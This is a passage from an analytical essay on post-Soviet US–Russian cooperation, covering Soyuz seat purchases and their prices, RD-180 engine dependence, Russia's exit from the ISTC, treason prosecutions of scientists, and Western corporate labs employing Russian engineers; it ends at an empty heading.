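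The Russian state also had more to lose. Completing Iran's Bushehr reactor was worth at least $800 million, twice the highest estimate for the Indian contract and about as much as NASA paid Russia from 1994 to 1998. The Bushehr money went to the atomic energy complex. Nobody asked Russia to cancel Bushehr to satisfy Section 6, but officials who wanted more reactor sales had reason to stay on good terms with Tehran, and a crackdown on other dealings with Iran might have put those sales at risk.

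Washington's threat was also weaker. In July 1993 the administration could still withhold Russia's invitation to join the space station. By 1996 the payments had begun and the station's design depended on Russian modules. The administration penalized individual organizations but continued the space payments. When Congress finally restricted those payments, it had to exempt the Service Module because the station could not do without it.

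The Indian bargain also allowed a compromise, since Russia could still sell the engines. Section 6 did not reward partial progress. Koptev could tighten control over his own companies, but his agency would receive no new money unless the US president could vouch for the whole Russian government. With each year that other ministries went on dealing with Iran, Koptev had less reason to keep trying. Apart from the $14 million for docking hardware, his agency got no relief until 2005, when Congress changed the law because NASA needed seats on Soyuz.

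## Who depended on whom: Soyuz seats and RD-180 engines

NASA needed those seats because it had never built a lifeboat for the station. The partners had divided the essential jobs so that neither the American nor the Russian half could run for long alone. American solar arrays produce most of the electricity and feed some of it to the Russian segment. Traces of air slowly drag the station into a lower orbit, and Russian engines on the Service Module and Progress cargo craft have done most of the work of raising it again. One American and one Russian must also be aboard at all times to operate the two segments, according to SpacePolicyOnline.

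The partners divided responsibility for crew return in the same way. According to Smith and Squassoni's *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)* (2005), Russia had to provide a way home for three people throughout the station's life, and NASA had to provide one for four more once construction ended. Russia used the Soyuz, a three-seat capsule that stays docked for about six months at a time.

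### How the free flights ran out

Under a 1996 agreement, Russia owed NASA 11 Soyuz craft to carry American crews and bring them home, in exchange for services from NASA. The agreement was meant to cover the years before NASA had its own lifeboat, but President Bush canceled the lifeboat project in 2001 as the space station's costs rose. The shuttle could not serve as the lifeboat because its power supply limited how long it could stay docked.

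In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and NASA grounded the fleet until July 2005. During those two and a half years only Soyuz carried crews to the station, and Russia charged NASA nothing. In January 2004 Bush announced that the shuttle would retire in 2010, although NASA did not expect its successor before 2014.

The eleventh Soyuz left in October 2005 and was due back in April 2006. After that Russia owed NASA no seats, and Russian officials said repeatedly that they would not keep providing them free. Without them, American astronauts could have stayed on the station only while a shuttle was docked there. Henry Sokolski, who ran a nonproliferation research center in Washington, told SpaceNews in 2005 that "there was plenty of warning on this." He had a point, since Bush had canceled the lifeboat four years earlier and Section 6 was older still.

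### Congress makes exceptions

The law left NASA few options. In March 2005 congressional researchers suggested buying Russian designs and building Soyuz in the United States, or deciding that the ban did not cover Energia, the company that made Soyuz. They also mentioned flying the shuttle for longer, or having no Americans on the station between shuttle visits. NASA preferred to change the law, and in July it asked Congress for permission to buy Russian goods and services for the station with no time limit.

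Many members disliked the idea. In May the House had voted for a statement that Congress should not weaken the Act to serve "lesser policy priorities", which some took to mean the station. But Dana Rohrabacher, who had helped draft Section 6, told a hearing in June that the strategy "has not worked". He blamed both presidents for threatening Russia without offering it any incentive to stop helping Iran.

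Senator Richard Lugar, co-sponsor of the Nunn–Lugar amendment, introduced a narrower exemption. It covered only station work that Russia delivered before 2012, and the president had to report every Russian recipient to Congress. The House added Syria to the law, reportedly to make up for loosening it for Russia. Bush signed the bill on 22 November 2005. It made possible a contract of more than $700 million for Soyuz and Progress flights through 2011, according to Space.com's *Bush Signs NASA Budget, Soyuz Waiver Into Law*.

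Congress renewed the exemption in 2008, despite worsening relations with Russia, because the United States could not do without Soyuz seats. A Soyuz took 36 months to build, so NASA had to order that year to have seats in 2012. Russia went to war with Georgia in August, and on 8 September Bush withdrew from Congress a civilian nuclear agreement with Russia that the United States could do without for a while. But on 30 September he signed a spending bill that extended the Soyuz exemption to July 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service.

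In 2013 Congress extended the exemption to the end of 2020. In December 2019, when the American replacements for the shuttle were still not flying crews, it added another five years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing*. None of these extensions required Russia to do anything about Iran. Section 6 remained law but had lost its main threat, because Russia could earn more from NASA than it had in the 1990s without any presidential certification.

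### What NASA paid

NASA bought 70 Soyuz seats for $3.9 billion for flights from 2006 to 2020, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). The average price of a round trip was $55.4 million, but the price rose steeply over the period.

| Flights | Price per seat |
|---|---|
| 2007 and 2008 | $21.8 million |
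| Contract before April 2013 | About $65 million |
| 2016 to mid-2017 | $70.6 million |
| 2017 to 2019, five seats bought through Boeing | $74.7 million |
| 2018 | About $82 million |
| September 2019 and April 2020 | $86 million |

The 2007 and 2008 figures come from Business Insider's *Here's how much it now costs for American astronauts to ride* (2016), which reproduced an earlier chart from the inspector general. The two prices around 2013 come from The Christian Science Monitor's *$70 million per seat* (2013), and the others come from the inspector general's reports. NASA later paid as much as $90 million for a seat.

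The price almost quadrupled in ten years. At the 2008 price, plus a fifth for American inflation, NASA would have spent about $1.8 billion on all 70 seats. The other $2.1 billion it paid is a rough upper limit on what Russia gained from having no competitor. The gain was probably smaller, because Russian wages and prices rose faster than American ones and the early seats may have been underpriced.

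Another comparison suggests that Russia did not charge whatever it liked. Space.com's *Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon* reports the inspector general's estimates of about $90 million for a seat on Boeing's new Starliner capsule and about $55 million for one on SpaceX's Crew Dragon. At $86 million, a Soyuz seat cost less than a Starliner seat but more than a Crew Dragon seat. The Soyuz, however, was a decades-old design whose development the Soviet Union had paid for.

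Energia had settled a lawsuit over the debts of the Sea Launch rocket venture by giving Boeing the right to sell the five seats. NASA paid Boeing $373.5 million for them, so in effect the American government covered a Russian company's debt to an American one.

Congress also prolonged the dependence that its exemptions allowed. In 2010 NASA began paying American companies to develop crew capsules, which it hoped would fly by 2015. From 2011 to 2013 Congress gave this program $1.24 billion of the $2.18 billion the president requested, according to figures in NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016). By 2016 the shortfall since 2011 had reached $1.1 billion. Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion* reported the inspector general's calculation that capsules ready in 2015 would have saved NASA close to $1 billion in payments to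 Russia for 2017 and 2018, about as much as Congress had withheld. Full funding might not have avoided the whole bill, though, because by 2016 technical problems with the capsules were causing most of the delay.

Smith and Squassoni reported in 2005 that some people feared Russia would charge exorbitant prices as the only supplier, while others feared NASA would lose its drive to build a replacement once it could buy Soyuz seats. Prices did rise sharply, but NASA kept asking for a replacement and Congress held back the money.

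### Why Lockheed bought a Russian engine

The law that kept NASA from buying Soyuz seats before 2005 also kept it from sending station cargo on the Atlas V, an American rocket. The Atlas V's first stage used the RD-180, an engine that the Russian company Energomash made near Moscow. Lockheed Martin chose the engine in the mid-1990s, when the Air Force was paying for a new generation of rockets to launch military satellites. The RD-180 burned kerosene more efficiently than any American engine of its size, and it was cheap. The first large order was for up to 101 engines at about $1 billion, or roughly $10 million each.

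The Clinton administration welcomed the work the RD-180 gave Russian engineers but saw the risk of relying on Russia. At a U.S. Senate hearing two decades later, a senator recalled that Defense Secretary William Perry had approved the engine on condition that American production begin within four years. That never happened. Copying the engine in the United States would have cost far more than importing it, and the importers kept a stockpile there instead.

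The RD-180 was reliable, powering 68 successful launches in a row between 2000 and May 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch at a Crossroads* (2016). In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed combined their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). ULA's other rocket, the Delta IV, had an American engine but cost much more. The Pentagon therefore came to rely on Russian engines to launch some of the satellites it used to watch Russia.

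### The ban of 2014 and its reversal

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress barred the Pentagon from using newly ordered RD-180s for military launches and authorized $220 million to develop a replacement. A congressional aide told The Moscow Times (2014) that the compromise dealt with concerns about competition "without rewarding the Russians for their behavior".

The ban hurt ULA before it hurt Russia. According to Fortune (2015), a strict reading of the law left ULA with enough engines to compete for only five of the 34 military launches due between 2015 and 2022, while an amendment would have let it compete for 18. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence wanted the law relaxed, but John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted to stop using the engines as soon as possible. ULA's only rival, SpaceX, made its own engines and had sued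 for the right to compete for the same launches, so the dispute over Russian engines also affected who would get the contracts.

In December 2015 Congress lifted the ban through a spending bill, after what AmericaSpace (2015) called one of the most bitter congressional fights in decades over space and foreign policy. Lawmakers had worried that the ban would drive ULA out of business and leave the Pentagon with only SpaceX. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, told Fortune (2016) that the military needed "two affordable and reliable means into space" and could not get a new engine in less than six years.

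The dispute then turned to how many engines to allow. The Air Force estimated that it needed 18 more, and the House was willing to allow them. Senators on the Armed Services Committee thought nine would be enough because American industry could have a replacement by 2019, according to ExecutiveGov. Congress settled on 18, with a deadline at the end of 2022.

Both forecasts were too optimistic. ULA's next rocket, the Vulcan, uses engines from the American company Blue Origin. It first flew in January 2024, and the Space Force certified it for military satellites in March 2025, six years after the senators' date and three years after Work's.

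### The halt of 2022

In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency, announced that Russia would stop supplying the engines and servicing those it had sold. He said Americans could fly to space on "broomsticks". By his count, Russia had supplied 122 RD-180s, of which 98 had flown. At the price of the first order, the 122 engines would have cost about $1.2 billion, but the real total was higher because later engines cost more.

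The threat came too late to do much harm. ULA had stopped selling Atlas V launches in 2021 and had received every engine it needed for the flights it had already sold, including Boeing's Starliner missions. It said it could fly them without Russian help. The last military satellite to use an Atlas V launched in July 2024, so by late 2026 the Pentagon no longer relied on the engine.

The cutoff did hurt Northrop Grumman, which launched cargo to the space station on its Antares rocket. Antares used a related Russian engine and a first stage that Yuzhmash built in Ukraine. The company flew its remaining rockets, moved its cargo craft to SpaceX's Falcon 9 and hired an American company to build a new first stage.

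### Did the dependence give Russia leverage?

A supplier without competitors can usually demand something in return for its goods, and critics of the purchases expected Russia to do so. The price of seats and the exemption that Congress passed within weeks of the Georgian war support their view, as do the limits of American sanctions. In 2016 the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Frank Kendall, was still waiting for the Treasury to rule on whether the sanctions over Ukraine covered the engine purchases, but he thought they did not, according to Defense Daily's *Russian Sanctions Not Impacting RD-180 Purchase*. Congress wrote a similar exception into its 2017 sanctions law, which could not impede Russian supplies for space launches by NASA or any other customer outside the Defense Department, according to a section in the U.S. Code (2017).

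Russia gained money and some protection for its space companies. It is harder to find anything it gained from threats. In spring 2014, Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin suggested that NASA could send its astronauts up by trampoline. He also said Russia would bar the RD-180 from American military launches and leave the station in 2020. Russia had strong leverage because NASA had no other way to send astronauts to the station and the Air Force had no ready replacement for the engine. Yet the United States kept its sanctions over Crimea, and Russia went on flying the astronauts and delivering the engines.

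Russia could not carry out the threat without losing the income. The six seats for 2018 alone were worth $490 million, and Energomash had no other customer for the RD-180. Business Insider was right that NASA could do little about the price, but Roscosmos, as the Russian space agency is now known, needed the money.

The threats probably helped to end the dependence. Congress provided $220 million for a new engine, and in December 2015 it gave the crew capsules the president's full request for the first time in six years. Crimea may not be the only reason, since the price of seats was also rising, but Russia had made it much easier to argue for American capsules.

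The American capsules took a long time to replace Soyuz. In late 2019 NASA's inspector general warned that the agency might soon have only one astronaut on the station, because Roscosmos was halving its Soyuz flights in the expectation that the capsules would be ready. Research time on the station would have fallen from 1,786 hours to 143 over six months. Even if NASA paid for more Soyuz craft, Roscosmos could not build them quickly, because each took three years. By then this delay was a greater danger to NASA than a Russian decision to withhold a Soyuz.

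SpaceX ended the shortage in 2020, when Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts. NASA had awarded SpaceX and Boeing about $8.5 billion for the two capsules and their first flights, more than twice what it had paid for Soyuz seats. Boeing still depended on Russia because its Starliner capsule launches on the Atlas V, which uses Russian RD-180 engines. During its design reviews, Boeing had to plan for the possibility that those engines would become unavailable.

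### Did it bind both sides?

Defenders of the station argue instead that the two countries kept cooperating because each needed the other. The years after 2020, when NASA no longer relied on Soyuz, are a good test. If money alone had held the partnership together, it should have ended when the payments did, and the war in Ukraine would have given both governments an excuse to leave.

Instead, in July 2022, five months after the invasion, the two agencies agreed to swap seats. Three Russians were to fly on Crew Dragon and three Americans on Soyuz by 2024, according to Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлят перекрестные полеты на МКС*, and neither side would pay the other. That same month the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, said Russia would leave the station after 2024. But Russia later agreed to stay until 2028, and in July 2026 until 2030.

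The swaps protect the station against the loss of either craft. If a fault grounded Soyuz and only Americans flew on Crew Dragon, nobody aboard would know how to run the Russian segment. The American segment would have the same problem if Crew Dragon were grounded and only Russians flew on Soyuz. In November 2026, NASA spokesman Joshua Finch described the arrangement as insurance against a problem with one spacecraft, a medical emergency, or an early return that takes a whole crew home, according to Profile's *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года* (2026).

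Each side still has reasons to stay in the partnership. Russia does not plan to launch the first module of its own station until 2028, so its cosmonauts have no other station to go to. When the NASA Office of Inspector General last reviewed the two American capsules, NASA had certified only one for regular crew flights, and Boeing's Starliner still lacked approval.

Russia needed the income from the RD-180, but none of its own rockets or spacecraft relied on anything ULA sent in return. Once ULA had its last engines and a replacement on the way, neither side lost much by ending the trade. The space station partners, by contrast, would each have lost the use of their own segment if they had stopped cooperating. This suggests that shared hardware did more than goodwill or payments to keep the station partnership going after 2022. But these are only two cases, and the station also had more public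 prestige and a crew whose lives were at stake.

The two countries' dependence on each other aboard the station did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea or invading Ukraine, and both governments kept the station out of their wider quarrel largely by treating it as an exception. Each side also had to live with faults in the other's equipment. Air has leaked for several years from a transfer tunnel at the end of the Russian segment. In June 2026 five of the seven people aboard had to shelter in Crew Dragon while the other two prepared for major repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead, and it still disagrees with NASA about how serious the leak is.

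## Did joint science tie Russia to the West?

Both governments kept the space station out of their quarrels, but in the 1990s supporters of joint science had hoped for more. They expected Russian scientists who worked with Western colleagues to lobby for a democratic, pro-Western country. They also thought foreign partners would open up institutes that the Soviet state had closed to outsiders, and that both sides would have too much to lose from a confrontation. Russia instead left the ISTC, imprisoned scientists who had worked on European projects, and invaded Ukraine.

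### What the supporters hoped for

Russians were among the first to make the case. In *SOS! Save Our Science!*, Sagdeev (1992) denied that aid to former Soviet scientists was charity. He argued that the West would gain technology and knowledge, and that the aid would help make democratic change irreversible. George Soros had a similar aim when he announced $100 million for former Soviet scientists in December 1992. Goodman, in *Noted Researchers Laud Donation To Russian Science*, reported that Soros wanted to create "science in the spirit of open society". In the Soviet system, senior scientists had received the funding and shared it out among their juniors. Soros planned to pay individuals on merit, so a young researcher would no longer need a patron.

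American officials had the same hope for the space station. In his State of the Union address in January 1994, Clinton said that Russian scientists would help build it "instead of building weapons in space" (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1994). He added that democracies don't attack each other. That month he and Yeltsin issued a statement calling joint work in space "a key expression" of their new relationship (The American Presidency Project). In June NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, told journalists that the two countries were "learning to trust one another" (*Space Exploration and America's Technological Future*, 1994). The House was to vote on the station within days, so Goldin had a reason to make it sound historic, but he also warned that success was not guaranteed.

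The historian Loren Graham, who had taken part in the aid programs, explained in *Why the Silence* (2022) why scientists seemed the right people to start with. He thought they supported the idea of a normal, democratic Russia more than perhaps any other group, and many had worked with Westerners even during the Cold War. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, had told him that talking about science with Soviet colleagues built enough trust to talk about arms control afterwards. Graham summed up the belief as "Better science was a path to better politics." But he also recalled that, among supporters, liberals cared most about democracy, business people about markets, military specialists about proliferation, and scientists about science.

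### How Russia left the ISTC

The Russian government lost interest in the ISTC several years before leaving it. According to Schweitzer (2012), by 2006 its spokesmen were saying that underemployed weapons scientists had finished moving into civilian work, and some officials called the center a "competitor". On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw within six months, without giving an explanation (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Parliament had never ratified the founding agreement, which probably made it easier to leave by decree.

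The countries that funded the center tried to slow the departure. The ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board* (2010) records that they held Russia would have to stay until at least the end of 2014 for current projects to finish. Lisa Bergstrom, a student of international relations, wrote in *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* (WMD Junction, 2011) that the future of some 342 projects was uncertain for nine months before Russia agreed to let the funded ones finish. The Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015, and the secretariat moved to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. Kazakhstan and five other former Soviet republics kept their projects, so the center continued without Russia, which had most of the weapons scientists.

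The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* quoted Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the center's founding, as saying, "The mission has been accomplished." Russia then had almost $500 billion in currency reserves, and its government had come to see foreign aid as an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s. According to Bergstrom, Russian officials had long resented the center's tax-free status and feared military and commercial spying. Rosatom, the state company that had replaced the atomic energy ministry, also expected to win contracts abroad ahead of the donor countries' nuclear firms. Schweitzer thought the most decisive factor was probably that nobody in the government would take responsibility for the center once Rosatom had turned to more profitable business.

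Russia's relations with the West were fairly good in 2010, so confrontation cannot explain the decision. That year Russia signed the New START treaty with the United States, which limited both countries' nuclear arsenals, and supported new UN sanctions on Iran. The grants gave the Russian government a reason to cooperate only while it was short of money.

Later withdrawals did follow a quarrel. In October 2016, while American sanctions over Crimea were in force, Putin suspended an agreement on disposing of weapons-grade plutonium. World Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from US nuclear cooperation* reports that in the same week his government suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear energy research and ended another on converting Russian research reactors to low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to use in a bomb. The political scientist Henry Hale, quoted in PONARS Eurasia's *In Some Ways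 Russia's Leadership Really Does Want Cooperation with the West*, thought that Russia was dropping agreements of mostly symbolic value to make bad relations more damaging for Washington. If Hale was right, Moscow was threatening the United States with the loss of joint work, a threat that supporters of such work in the 1990s had expected to restrain Moscow.

### Treason cases

Russia's security services also made it more dangerous for scientists to work with foreigners. In 2004 a Russian court sentenced Igor Sutyagin, an arms control researcher, to 15 years on charges of informing for a British company that prosecutors linked to American intelligence. The same year, Valentin Danilov, a physicist who had worked under a contract with China, got 14 years. Both said they had used only open sources. In 2012 parliament widened the definition of treason to include almost any help, even advice, to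 a foreign state or organization working against Russia's security.

Several later cases arose from joint European research. Viktor Kudryavtsev, a rocket scientist in his seventies, was in custody in 2018, charged with sending secrets to a Belgian institute that had been his partner in an EU-funded project. He died in 2021 without a trial. In 2023 Anatoly Gubanov and Valery Golubkin of the Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute received 12-year sentences over their work on HEXAFLY-INT, a European-led study of a hypersonic passenger aircraft. Golubkin's defenders said that his institute had checked his reports for secrets before he sent them.

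Three specialists in hypersonic flight at an institute in Novosibirsk faced similar charges. In a 2023 open letter, their colleagues wrote that the institute had reviewed the men's publications and found nothing secret. The colleagues added that they no longer saw how to do their own jobs. Two of the three, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, were sentenced to 14 and 15 years in 2024. Shiplyuk's case reportedly concerned a conference in China, so choosing partners in a country friendlier to Russia did not keep scientists safe.

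The courts held these trials in secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone passed on classified data. Hypersonic research is sensitive, and Russia was deploying hypersonic missiles in those years. But the government had approved its institutes' part in the European projects, and a scientist who followed the rules could still go to prison years later. The government had been much more lenient in the 1990s, when Russian institutes, including Gubanov and Golubkin's, were making missile deals with Iran.

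### The breaks after 2022

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western institutions ended much of the remaining joint science within weeks. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology left Skoltech, a university near Moscow it had helped create. The European Space Agency gave up its plan to launch a Mars rover with Russia, and the European Union stopped paying Russian organizations for research. In June 2022 the White House told American agencies to wind down their ties with Russian state institutes. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, let its agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, ending the participation of several hundred scientists at Russian institutes.

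Russia also ended some joint work. In December 2024 Putin signed a law canceling a 2003 agreement with the United States and European countries that covered the disposal of old nuclear submarines, according to www1.ru's *Russia Withdraws from Joint Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Program with the US* (2024). Russia had once needed foreign money for this work, and the partner countries wanted it done because the submarines could contaminate northern seas.

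The 2022 invasion of Ukraine did great harm to Russian science, as supporters of joint projects had predicted in the 1990s. But the scientists who lost their projects had not decided to invade. Several thousand Russian scientists and science journalists signed an open letter against the war, while many university rectors signed a statement supporting it. Some Russian scientists were pro-Western by then, and Western contacts may have helped make them so. They could not influence the decision to invade, and they risked prosecution for protesting.

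Russia had begun to look elsewhere for a partner in space before the invasion. In 2021, it signed a memorandum with China on a joint lunar station. According to a 2025 account by Daniel Balazs of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the partners agreed on the project's legal framework in 2022 and signed an agreement in May 2025 to build a nuclear power plant on the Moon. They plan a basic base near the lunar south pole by 2035 and a larger one by 2045. Russia found Artemis, the American lunar program, too centered on the United States. By 2025, at least 56 countries had signed the American-led Artemis Accords, while about a dozen had joined the Chinese and Russian project.

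Russia did not join Artemis, the next American project, even after selling Soyuz seats to NASA and sharing crews on the International Space Station for two decades. Part of the reason may be that NASA led Artemis from the start, whereas Russia had helped to design and build the station and ran half of it.

### Why the station lasted

The largest surviving project is the space station, which Russia has agreed to help run until 2030. The two governments have not agreed on a successor. Russia also remains a member of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, and CERN kept its separate agreement with an international physics institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

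In *From Russia With Love* (2026), the economist Stephen Roach argued that the International Space Station lasted because it was designed so that neither side could operate it alone. He also argued that leaving would have wasted the money already spent, and that crews and ground staff had come to see themselves as one team. The engineering argument is the strongest, since CERN also had friendly international teams and still broke with Russia. ITER fits it too, because each member supplies parts that the others need. But Roach was arguing for joint science between the United States and China, and the station offers only limited support for that, because the American and Russian governments kept it going without becoming less hostile.

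### Three explanations

In *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, Schweitzer (2013) blames the donors. According to the publisher's summary, he argues that the United States and its partners never stopped treating Russia as a recipient of aid. Russia had little choice in the 1990s, but by 2006 it could pay for its own research and wanted equal status. Schweitzer admitted that he too had urged the ISTC to stay on its existing course when changes in Russia called for new thinking.

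This explains the end of the ISTC fairly well. But Western governments had also asked Russia to pay more of the cost, as an equal partner would, and Russian officials saw little reason to. Russia was closer to an equal partner in the 2013 agreement on nuclear energy research, yet it suspended that agreement too. A more equal ISTC might have lasted beyond 2015, but it probably would not have survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

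Soros, by contrast, blamed the West for doing too little. He argued that if the Western democracies had "really engaged themselves", Russia could have been firmly on the road to an open society. Nobody can test that claim, and his own experience is a reason to doubt it. He estimated that two-thirds of his giving in Russia had paid for things a government normally provides, such as support for scientists and university textbooks, according to The Forward's *Soros Pulls the Plug on Russia's Open Society Institute*. He cut back in 2003 because he no longer wanted "to subsidize the Russian state". In 2015 Russian prosecutors banned his foundations as a threat to the constitutional order.

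Writing in WMD Junction, Bergstrom emphasized political power inside Russia. Soviet physicists, she argued, could reach the leadership. They helped persuade it to accept the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1986 Soviet and American scientists set up monitoring stations near each other's test sites to show that a complete ban could be verified. By 1986 half of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had trained and worked as scientists or engineers, whereas by 2011 many of the most powerful politicians were veterans of the security services. The scientists who had gained most from the ISTC strongly supported it but could not save it.

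The treason cases and the ignored letter of 2022 fit her account. But she acknowledged that influential scientists did not always use their influence for peace. Viktor Mikhailov, the first post-Soviet minister of atomic energy, lobbied for nuclear testing and called his memoir *I Am a Hawk*. The engineers in the Politburo of 1986 were also waging war in Afghanistan. So even if Russian scientists had kept their influence, they might not have favored the West.

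Joint science may also have had less power than its supporters claimed. Exchanges between American and Soviet scientists continued through the Cuban missile crisis and the invasion of Czechoslovakia without preventing either. Graham was an exchange scholar in Moscow during the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when he and his Russian and American friends debated whether, if war came, to hide in a basement or stand in the street and die quickly. Graham, who apparently wrote his essay before the 2022 invasion, accepted that the aid was probably a failure judged by relations between the two governments. He argued that this was the wrong test for the university program he had worked on, which aimed to bring research into Russian universities, a goal the Russian government later adopted.

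That is a fair defense of one program, but it doesn't cover the promises of Clinton, Sagdeev and Soros, who had told the public to expect political change. Their hope seems to have depended on scientists influencing leaders, and Western grants could not give them that influence. Contact helped with arms control while Soviet physicists had access to the leadership, but did little once they lost it. Bergstrom's account and the more skeptical one are therefore compatible, and together they explain more than the donors' mistakes do.

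The evidence for any of these explanations is thin. Charbonneau (2020), in *Capturing the human side of Cold War science*, a review of a history by Gerson Sher, observed that historians had paid little attention to American money for Russian science after 1991. Sher, a former American program manager, relied mainly on people who had spent their careers on cooperation. Schweitzer and Graham had spent their careers on it too. All of them had reason to think the work worthwhile, which makes Graham's admission of failure between governments more convincing.

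### Did the grants help Russia rearm?

If most weapons scientists stayed in Russia, the government could later put them back to work on weapons. The Moscow Times reported in 2011 that Russia had begun a $700 billion program to modernize its nuclear and conventional forces by 2020. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, told the newspaper that whatever good the ISTC had done "it probably undid by supporting these institutes". Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, replied that Russian weapons mattered less than Iranian or North Korean ones because "we're not on the verge of war" with Russia. Russia's annexation of Crimea three years later weakened his argument.

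But Sokolski's charge also goes beyond the evidence. The ISTC spent a little over $1 billion in 17 years, or about $60 million a year, and some of that was spent outside Russia. The modernization program cost roughly $70 billion a year, more than a thousand times as much.

The grants could have made a bigger difference in the 1990s, when the state wasn't paying salaries on time. At Arzamas-16, about 1,200 of some 20,000 employees had ISTC grants in the mid-1990s. If they worked half-time on their projects, as grant holders did on average, the grants paid for about 3 percent of the laboratory's working time. That is too little to keep a weapons laboratory open, unless the 1,200 included many designers it could not have replaced. Nobody has published the names and specialties that would show whether they did.

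Without the grants, most scientists who left would probably have gone into trade or moved to the West, as others did. Either would have weakened Russia's weapons programs without helping Iran. The United States therefore paid to reduce a small risk of proliferation and accepted a somewhat stronger Russian weapons complex as a result. That seemed worthwhile in 1994, when officials hoped Russia would become a friendly democracy, but less so after 2022.

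Russia could also keep a weapons team without much Western help. The Makeyev bureau, whose American venture had failed in the 1990s, later designed the Sarmat, a heavy nuclear missile meant to replace the Soviet SS-18. By then the bureau had work from Russian military orders.

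## Foreign company laboratories in Russia and in China

The Makeyev engineers could stay in Russia once the military was ordering missiles again. Other Soviet specialists stayed because a foreign company paid for their work. Most of these companies stopped work in Russia within weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and a Chinese company hired some of the people they left behind. American companies also opened laboratories in China, and critics accused them of training the people who went on to run Chinese AI firms.

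### The first contracts

In May 1992 the American telephone company AT&T hired 100 fiber-optics physicists at the General Physics Institute in Moscow for $720 a year each. The Christian Science Monitor's *News Currents* reported that the scientists had suggested the low figure themselves to avoid trouble with their colleagues. The contract with AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, was worth several hundred thousand dollars, according to Tech Monitor. Salaries of $72,000 were a small part of it, and the rest paid for equipment, supplies and trips to the United States.

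Bell Laboratories' contract with the institute ran for a year at a time. The institute kept the Russian patent rights, and Bell Laboratories took the rights for the rest of the world. The ISTC's scientists got better terms two years later, because their institutes owned their inventions worldwide and the funding country received only a license.

Corning, the American glass and fiber maker, was also supporting Russian laboratories by July 1992, according to Physics Today's *AT&T and Corning, Taking Cue from Sun, Support Research in Russian Labs* (1992). In June 1998 it opened its own laboratory in St. Petersburg with about 30 scientists from two state institutes that worked on optics and glass chemistry. Glassonline's *Corning* (1998) called Corning the first Western company with an independent optics and photonics research laboratory in Russia. Unlike Bell Laboratories, which had paid people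 who stayed at their institute, Corning hired scientists away from theirs and into civilian jobs. The American grant programs seldom achieved this, but Corning did so for only about 30 people.

### Sun and Boris Babayan's team

State funding for Babayan's computer designers stopped in 1991, according to the Computer History Museum's *Babayan, Boris oral history* (2012). Sun Microsystems had first approached them in 1990. By March 1992 about 50 people from his 2,000-person division were adapting SPARC, Sun's processor design, for supercomputers. David Ditzel, who ran the project for Sun, said the company might not have been able to afford the team at Western salaries. He would not say who would own the ideas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Microsystems Taps Russians for Computing Talent* (1992).

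In September Sun added 33 software engineers in Moscow, St. Petersburg and Novosibirsk. They worked under exclusive contracts on compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Babayan said that without Sun "our teams would be destroyed in a short period of time". He was speaking at a press conference held by Sun, his customer, but the claim is believable because his funding had collapsed.

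American export controls limited what he got in return. Halfhill (1992), in *Sun Expands Alliance With Russian Computer Scientists*, reported that Sun could not send the team anything more powerful than one of its modest workstations. The rules at the time also barred the Russians from buying the finished software they were helping to write. Peter Wolcott, an American expert on Soviet computing, warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Sun's Russians* (1992) that Russia would benefit little if the researchers were only doing "yardwork" for Sun.

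The arrangement lasted 12 years. In May 2004 Intel, the American chip maker, hired Babayan and most of the people around him from Elbrus MCST, the company that had grown out of Sun's Moscow center, and from a related firm, Unipro. Estimates of the number hired are about 500 (Hachman 2004, *Intel Hires Elbrus Microprocessor Design Team*), about 600 (Semiconductor Digest 2004), and about 700 (prog.world, *Made at Intel. Acquisitions*, a memoir by a former head of Intel's Russian research). Intel also received a license to Elbrus's intellectual property.

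The memoir suggests that Intel may have made the deal to hurt Sun, because the Russians were doing a serious part of the work on Java, Sun's programming language. Intel put them to work on a free version of Java. When Sun made its own version public, Intel no longer needed the project, and more than 200 people in three cities lost their jobs. By 2014 only 30 percent of those hired in 2004 remained. The motive is the author's guess, but he was well placed to know about the layoffs.

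Sun had kept together a team that would probably have scattered. The team's skills also stayed available to Russia. Two months before the Intel deal, MCST began sending out samples of its own SPARC-compatible processor.

### Boeing in Moscow

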